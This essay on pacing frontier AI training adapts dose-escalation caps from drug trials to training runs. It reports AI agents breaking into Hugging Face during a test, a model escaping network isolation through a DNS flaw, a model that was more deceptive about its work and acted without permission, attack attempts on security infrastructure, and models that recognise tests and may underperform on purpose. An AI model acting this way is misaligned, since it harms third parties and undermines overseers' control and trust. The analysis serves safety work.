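In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had also paused RL training for two weeks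 on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold.

The post's second reason for slowing down concerns Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI had announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company based this assessment on internal evaluations and planned to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

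OpenAI set stricter conditions for the work that resumed. It required stronger isolation for workloads that ran model-written code, and it redesigned its network so that one compromised service could not open a path to the internet. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, it also required monitoring of all RL training and evaluations with tools. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

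OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing cost of investigating the break-in at $4 million to $15 million.

OpenAI restarted the large RL run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. It announced the restart in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, along with its conclusion that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI resumed work on Astra's successors at about the time it judged Astra to have passed the company's highest threshold. This was consistent with its framework, which requires safeguards for Critical capability but does not prohibit further training.

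The evidence about Astra's abilities was strong. It scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate assessment led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer.

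OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misuse these abilities. It simulated the conditions of the July incident and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried.

These results are for Astra, but the restarted run would produce a different model. Neither post gives a probability that the run would pass another threshold or produce a model that the new safeguards could not contain. The posts also don't name the people who approved the pause or the restart.

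### A second pause and a shelved model

On 20 September, a research model in training got through OpenAI's network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. It exploited a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The company had begun strengthening its network isolation in August, and the large run had been going for just over three weeks.

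OpenAI also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). Jain said it was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

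This decision concerned a release, not a training run. GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models whose training OpenAI had paused, and the company hoped to put the same base model through more RL. The case is still relevant to approving runs because it suggests that good behaviour in one model is weak evidence about its successor. OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it stayed within its authorised scope, but the next version was worse at this.

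### Safety cases before further training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier RL run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea to the development of AI systems, including their training.

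卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how OpenAI would approve a run. The safety case has to cover how the training discourages misbehaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. Someone from another team then looks for holes in the argument, independently assesses the risk and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders review the case, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice-president of research, and each of them can veto the run.

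Approval can also lapse. If a new security flaw or other problem undermines the safety case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run at once. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

The veto gives the decision to the most worried reviewer, which favours caution, but how much caution depends on who the reviewers are. In 卜's account, OpenAI gives them no numerical limit to apply, so two reviewers could read the same dissent report, agree on a 5% chance of a serious failure, and still disagree about whether to veto the run.

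The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only RL training. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced them, and that a model needed a safety review before employees could use it and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group may take part in these decisions. OpenAI also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. According to IT之家, the company can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, which shortens a dangerous episode but does not make one less likely to begin.

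### Testing after each multiple of compute

Earlier policies tied safety tests to growth in effective compute, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum summary of the company's first framework, describes a plan to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled. According to SaferAI's *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested after every fourfold increase. Over a 16-fold increase, OpenAI would have tested at least four times and Anthropic twice.

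SaferAI considered a factor of four potentially unsafe. It cited research in which in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Tests at every fourfold increase would have caught that change partway through, because any fivefold range includes at least one test. SaferAI was worried about faster changes. An ability that emerged over a threefold increase could appear entirely between two of Anthropic's tests, but not between two of OpenAI's.

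Like a limit on each dose increase, such a rule does not depend on a model of where the danger lies. But it only sets the spacing between tests. A developer whose AI model passed could keep scaling, and the early policies relied on other conditions to stop the scaling. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three developers' policies, all of which called for halting development if the safeguards were insufficient.

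Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained something close to a safety case in 2025. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes its requirement for an "affirmative case" that the company had brought the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals down to "acceptable levels". Anthropic would escalate high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. The word "acceptable" leaves as much to judgement as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize".

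Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's decision to pause therefore depends partly on its rivals' progress, which doesn't affect how dangerous its next model is.

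Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents.

### A proposed limit on perplexity

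In late November, OpenAI proposed tying common limits to perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers can measure it before they know what a model can do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

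Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. On OpenAI's own code, this average fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a model at 0.76 typically gave it about 47%. Pachocki says groundbreaking results in mathematics began at 0.76.

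He expects more transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He also acknowledges that nobody could have known beforehand where the earlier ones would appear. Developers can therefore set a limit in terms of perplexity, as a drug's dose limit is set in milligrams, but they have no curve that relates perplexity to danger.

The scale also does not register gains from step-by-step reasoning, which developers strengthen after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity alone would have accounted for almost none of the progress between them. Equal steps on the scale also may not be equally risky. Pachocki expects small improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as perplexity nears its unknown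 minimum.

Comparing companies is difficult too, because they use different data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports this objection from Microsoft's AI chief and adds that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor the model. It left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

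### Triggers instead of a probability

OpenAI stopped work in July and September because of incidents. In August it slowed Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold, and later confirmed that it had. Each time, the company was responding to a model that already existed, whereas EWOC's cap applies to a dose before anyone has received it.

This difference in timing probably mattered for Astra. On 18 August, 11 days after OpenAI announced that the model might be Critical, many of its workloads were still paused because they did not meet the security standard for such a model. If Astra already had Critical capabilities on 7 August, it acquired them before the required safeguards were ready.

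The "cannot rule out" standard is the closest to a cap on probability, because OpenAI acted on it while still uncertain. Taken literally, it would set the cap at zero, but a developer can almost never rule out a possibility completely. So in practice, people at the company decide how much doubt is enough to act on.

Developers have good reasons to rely on judgement. If nobody could predict which capabilities would emerge at which perplexity, a probability for the next run would depend mostly on the prior, as the second patient's dose does in a drug trial. OpenAI also argues that each new level of capability adds complexity, which makes it hard for AI safety cases to be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Whether passing a capability threshold causes harm also depends on the safeguards, which are hard to quantify.

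These are strong reasons not to base the decision on a calculated probability alone, but weaker reasons not to publish one. Reviewers who approve a run must already believe that the risk is low enough. If they wrote down their estimates, others could check over many runs whether events rated 5% likely happened about 5% of the time.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung discuss risk thresholds, which are numerical limits on the risk of harm itself, such as a maximum increase in the probability that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. A developer following this advice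 would still have to decide how sure it must be that the next training run will not cross a capability threshold.

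## A capped probability of overshoot for the next AI training run

The people who approve OpenAI's training runs have no numerical limit to apply. A developer could set one by adapting EWOC. It would train the next model with the largest amount of compute that keeps the probability of crossing a capability threshold, given the evidence so far, at or below a stated α. This α is an overshoot bound, the general form of EWOC's feasibility bound.

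The dose becomes the effective compute of the next run, and the MTD becomes the effective compute at which a model would first cross the threshold. The developer tests the finished model for the dangerous ability, just as a clinician watches a patient for a DLT.

The simplest AI version needs no target rate θ, because it assumes that a model has the ability if and only if its training compute exceeds a threshold. Crossing that threshold, like an overdose, does not necessarily harm anyone.

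### The size of the next run

Suppose a developer believes that the threshold lies somewhere between 1 and 100 times the compute of its last run. It spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of compute, so the threshold is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 times as between 10 and 100. The probability that a run m times as large as the last one crosses the threshold is then

P(overshoot) = log(m) / log(100)

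and the largest run the cap allows is m = 100^α. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites an estimate that training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. The last column of the table uses that rate to show how long each increase would normally take.

| Cap α | Largest next run, relative to the last | Equivalent time at the usual growth rate |
|---|---|---|
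| 25% | 3.2 times | 10 months |
| 5% | 1.26 times | 2 months |
| 1% | 1.05 times | 12 days |

A 25% cap would hardly slow a developer that trains a new model every ten months, while a 1% cap would nearly halt it. As in the first drug trials, the prior determines the size of the first step. If the developer spread the probability evenly over compute itself instead of over its logarithm, the 25% cap would allow a run almost 26 times as large as the last.

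Now suppose the developer trains the model at 3.2 times the original compute, and a perfect test shows that it has not crossed the threshold. The threshold must then lie between 3.2 and 100 times the original compute, a range of about 32-fold. The next step can be up to 32^0.25, or 2.4-fold.

If the test misses 30% of crossings, a clean result is weaker evidence that the model is still below the threshold. The probability of a clean result was 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75, or 0.825, so the probability that the model has crossed the threshold unnoticed is 0.075/0.825, about 9%. That leaves 16 percentage points of the 25% allowance for the next step, which can be at most 1.8-fold.

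The risk at later steps depends on why the test misses crossings. If it misses them at random, the next test has another chance to catch a crossing that an earlier test missed. But if some dangerous models would pass every test of this kind, the risk of an undetected crossing grows with each step.

| Step, after clean results so far | Perfect test | Misses 30% at random | Misses the same 30% every time |
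|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Second | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Third | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Fourth | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Total growth in compute | 23 | 14 | 9 |

A test that never caught a crossing would leave the probability at 25% after the first step, and the cap would allow no further growth. The rule therefore lets a developer with better tests take larger steps, whereas a fixed limit on each increase stays the same however good the tests are.

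### Twenty steps

A developer that accepts a 25% chance of overshoot at each of twenty steps should expect five overshoots, if it strengthens its safeguards after each one and continues towards the next threshold. If it instead stops at the first overshoot, it has a 0.3% chance of completing all twenty steps. Investigators in a drug trial can accept several overdoses because most affect one patient, who usually recovers, and the investigators can then lower the dose. A developer that fears a single disaster needs to limit the total probability of overshoot across all its steps.

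Capping the chance of overshoot at 0.05% for each of twenty steps holds the chance of any overshoot to 1%, even if the steps are not independent, because the total chance cannot exceed the sum of the caps. But a 0.05% cap implies that an overshoot is 1,999 times as bad as an equal shortfall, compared with three times for the 25% cap in the fluorouracil trial. It would allow the next run only 0.23% more compute, about 15 hours of normal growth.

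With a cap this low, the size of the next step depends almost entirely on the tail of the prior. Suppose one reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the last model already crossed the threshold without anyone noticing. Under a 25% cap, this doubt would reduce the next step only from 3.2-fold to 3.1-fold, but under a 0.05% cap it would rule out any further run. Reviewers would be arguing over this number without any data that could distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance.

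Dividing the growth into smaller steps doesn't reduce the total risk either. Twenty steps of 0.23% raise the developer's compute to 1.05 times its original level, the same level it would reach in a single step under a 1% cap. In this example, the chance of ever crossing the threshold depends on how far compute rises, not on the number of steps. Gan uses a similar idea, *step hazard*, for the danger of advancing to a stronger model. This danger accrues with each gain in capability, regardless of how fast the gain comes.

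Small steps limit how far past the threshold a model can land. If the threshold lies somewhere within a 3.2-fold step, the model typically ends up at 1.8 times the threshold. With a 1.05-fold step, it ends up about 2% above. A developer that intends to keep going until it finds the threshold will certainly cross it. Its cap determines how often it stops to test and how large the overshoot can be.

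### Evidence for the prior

A phase I trial produces dozens of results on the same drug, while a developer has only a handful of frontier runs, each with different data and methods. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast when AI systems would reach certain milestones. It found that the public record could not support the forecast without strong extra assumptions because, although the milestones could be well defined, the results were not comparable enough over time.

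Small models don't reliably predict how well a larger model will perform on a specific task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that, as models grew, task performance closely fitted a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

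Larger collections of models give better results. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models to estimate the test score that only 2% of models exceed at each amount of pretraining compute. This is close to an overshoot bound. For example, they estimate that only 2% of models trained with 10^24 arithmetic operations would score above 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems. If 54% were the limit, a 2% cap would allow a run of that size.

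These curves were fitted to earlier models and checked against later ones. On four of the six tests, the share of later models above the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. That is accurate enough for planning a budget, but an error of two points could double the risk under a 2% cap. In mathematics, the curve kept rising over time, so later models exceeded the earlier fit more often than intended. The check also covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had reached, but the next frontier run will usually be larger than any before it.

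*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) is more optimistic, claiming to forecast when an ability will appear during training, with calibrated margins of error. To measure false alarms, the study included training runs in which the researchers had blocked the ability, for instance by removing the relevant data. A developer could not afford to repeat a frontier run many times in this way. But if the warning signs carried over from small models, a developer could stop a run partway, before the model crossed the threshold, whereas a drug trial cannot take back a dose once the patient has taken it.

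There is too little evidence to justify a cap of 0.05%, or even to distinguish it from a cap of 0.5%. Applying a cap of 25% or 10% depends less on the exact prior, since reviewers need only agree roughly on where the threshold is more likely to be. They could also calculate the next step under several reasonable priors and use the smallest step.

### When the same compute buys more

A milligram of a drug is the same in every trial, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computation. Suppose a developer takes the 1.26-fold step in computation that a 5% cap allows, and its new training method turns out to be twice as efficient. The effective step is then about 2.5-fold, with a 20% probability of overshoot.

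Measuring effective compute solves this only if the developer knows the gain in advance. If it thinks the new method is equally likely to make no difference or to double efficiency, even a run with the same raw compute as the last has a 7.5% probability of overshoot. A 5% cap would forbid that run. This is sensible, because adopting an untested method is itself a step of unknown size. The developer could first try the method on a smaller model, which would narrow the uncertainty without approaching the threshold.

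OpenAI proposed basing a limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and this would capture some of these gains automatically. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities, even when nobody could have predicted those capabilities. But perplexity doesn't capture the gains made after pretraining, which can be large. In the study of 7,000 models, pretrained models were already close to the best scores on tests of knowledge, but well below them in mathematics and in following instructions.

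### Models that recognise a test

An AI model could perform badly on purpose, whereas a patient cannot hide a severe side effect to get a higher dose for the next patient. The model would first need to notice that it was being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of ordinary use.

Each model's score is how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%. The models scored from 76% to 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

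These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not how often it considers the question unprompted or whether it then changes its behaviour. However, Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test changed models' safety-related behaviour. A model might also behave worse in a test because it realises that its actions have no real consequences, so recognition can cause false alarms as well as missed crossings.

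The measurement depends on which models are used. About 11% of the variation in the models' judgements of ordinary transcripts was due to which model had written them. Questions that worked well with one model sometimes did little better than guessing with another.

The last column of the table, where some dangerous models pass every test, is the most worrying for the overshoot bound. A developer can include this risk in the calculation, but it has to estimate how often this happens because it never sees the crossings that its tests miss. It could train models to hide an ability that it knows they have and count how often testers find it. This would give a rough figure, although a model that has learned to hide an ability by itself might be harder to catch. Until developers have such estimates, they should assume a substantial miss rate and take smaller steps as a result.

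### Harm that appears later

Some dangerous abilities may come to light only after people have used an AI model for months. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) models a general version of this problem. Reaching an untried level of something, such as a pollutant, may set off a catastrophe after a random delay, so one may already be under way because of past steps. The paper finds that the best policy can be to stop experimenting and resume later.

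The same happens under an overshoot bound. Suppose the developer has taken the 3.2-fold step, no test can detect a crossing immediately, and the chance that a crossing stays hidden halves each month. Right after training, the cap allows no further step. After a month with no sign of a problem, the probability of a hidden crossing has fallen from 25% to 14%, and the next step can be 1.5-fold. After three such months, the probability is 4% and the step can be 2.1-fold. The developer can calculate the value of waiting if it knows roughly how long problems take to appear. A version of EWOC for late side effects works in much the same way.

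### Harm that nobody can undo

If a crossing could lead to a permanent catastrophe, the case for capping each step is still strong, even though the developer could not lower the dose afterwards. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that can expand a technology but never reverse the expansion. The company learns both by expanding and by waiting, may know more than the regulator, and may care less about the harm. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the company can expand in each period and adjusting the cap as new information arrives.

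The proof supports capping the probability of overshoot, but it doesn't establish what the cap, α, should be. The regulator sets α by weighing the technology's expected benefits and harms, so the regulator still needs a prior and a judgement of how bad the harm would be.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* comes closest to proposing an explicit cap. It suggests that government could require each company to incur less than a 1% existential risk per month, as judged by independent assessors with employee-level access. This limits the probability of catastrophe, which can be much lower than the probability of overshoot. If one overshoot in 25 led to a catastrophe, a 25% chance of overshoot would mean a 1% chance of catastrophe.

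The figure comes from an illustrative calculation. The group supposes that the most dangerous period of AI development would last a year and a half at full speed and carry a 75% chance of AI takeover. It estimates that regulation could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Dividing the 40% among three companies gives a limit of roughly 1% per company per month, at which the total risk would reach 40% in 17 months. The group calls this limit "enormously high" and notes that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

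Gan examines whether a company could keep to a similar ceiling while delaying AI development by at most a year. In his scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without further safety research. Research would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take at least 17 months even with all the company's compute. The company would have 30 months in total, so it could meet both limits only if safety research were at least 57% as productive as he assumes. A policy designed for roughly that worst case would leave an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

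Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, and Gan takes his inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements. His result is most useful as a warning against promising both a probability and a date. A regulator who sets a maximum acceptable risk has to accept delays if research goes badly.

### Bounding harm with the most cautious plausible theory

EWOC's guarantee holds only on average over the prior, so it can fail badly for the particular drug or model that investigators are testing. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a guarantee that holds for the actual case. They want to block individual actions by an AI system, but their reasoning also applies to training runs.

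Bengio and colleagues' method starts with a list of theories about the world and updates the probability of each as data come in. To judge an action, it discards the least plausible theories, calculates the probability of harm under each remaining one, and takes the highest. They prove that if the method discards few enough theories, the true probability of harm stays at or below this estimate at every step, with a confidence chosen in advance.

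The proof requires that the true theory is on the list with a probability above zero, that the theories can be numbered one by one, and that someone has specified what counts as harm. A simpler version also requires observations to be independent and come from the same source, but successive training runs don't meet this condition.

The stronger guarantee makes the method extremely cautious. Suppose the threshold could be at any of 100 equally probable positions above the last run. To be 95% confident of keeping the true position on the list, the method must keep all 100. It then rules out any run that passes the lowest position, even though the threshold has only a 1% probability of being there. A 25% cap would let the run pass 25 of the positions.

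Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated game with ten possible actions. Higher rewards were better, but a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. A guardrail blocked any action whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeded a set limit. The method blocked almost every action when it kept many theories and allowed frequent explosions when it kept few. A guardrail that averaged over theories, as EWOC does, caused no explosions under a strict limit but many under a loose one.

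Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities did badly with a limit of 10%, because the risks add up over the course of a game. The game lasted up to 25 turns, and 25 actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of an explosion.

The paper also identifies a problem similar to hidden crossings. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the system records harm. Until a recording fails, both theories fit the data equally well, so the developer cannot determine which is right by collecting more data.

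### Exploring from a known safe point

Engineers face a similar problem when they tune a robot and must avoid settings that would break it. A popular method, SafeOpt, starts from settings already known to be safe and expands outwards. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that the method relies on a known limit to how fast safety can change from one setting to the next. In an AI version, if a model's safety score is at least 8 points above the minimum and each doubling of compute can lower it by at most 4 points, then two doublings are safe.

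This guarantee is attractive because it gives a high probability of never making an unsafe choice during the whole process. *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (2020) applies related learning methods, with explicit safety constraints, to phase I trials. But developers have no comparable limit for AI, where an ability may appear suddenly. They also cannot measure one safely, because each measurement requires a model they already know to be safe.

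SafeOpt also needs a mathematical bound on how irregular the safety curve can be. Users rarely know this bound, so instead of calculating the margin of error from it, they choose a convenient margin, such as two standard deviations. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one invented curve with that margin, and 2,862 runs broke the safety limit. They propose versions with valid margins, including one that needs only the limit on how fast safety can change. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), a newer method for robots, still suggests using a sufficiently large fixed margin in practice. If a developer used such a margin for training, the stated probability of overshoot would be unreliable, even though the rule looked precise.

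### A cap on access

A developer could also apply the bound to the number of people who may use a finished model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that reliable estimates of AI risk are hard to produce, whereas aviation regulators have data to work from.

Staged access would produce some of that data. Suppose the developer wants to cap at 25% the probability that the rate of serious incidents exceeds one per 1,000 users a month. With a flat prior on the rate, the developer would need about 1,400 users to go a month without an incident, or about 3,000 for a 5% cap. It could then admit more users and look for rarer problems. Each user adds an observation of the same model, just as each patient adds one of the same drug. The developer can also withdraw access after an incident, unless it has published the model for anyone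 to copy.

The first users may be unrepresentative, especially if the developer has vetted them, and a few thousand users provide little evidence about a one-in-a-million misuse. Feedback also takes time. *Gradual learning from incremental actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi, 2025) studies irreversible steps whose consequences emerge gradually. Acting sooner speeds up learning but closes off options. People who decide for themselves ignore the value of what others would learn from their actions, which a planned schedule for access could take into account.

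A cap on access addresses what Gan calls *state hazard*, the danger of having a model in operation. This danger grows with time, and pausing training does not stop it. But a cap on access does not address harm a model causes during training, and a cap that counted only customers would also miss much of the danger. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was involved.

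The AI Futures Project proposes restricting some internal use by letting companies use a model for AI research only if its training finished at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably have access to a model before it helped to build its successor, and the developer would have nine months of evidence about its behaviour. But the developer would still have to choose a step for the training run itself before that evidence existed, so it would also need a cap on training.
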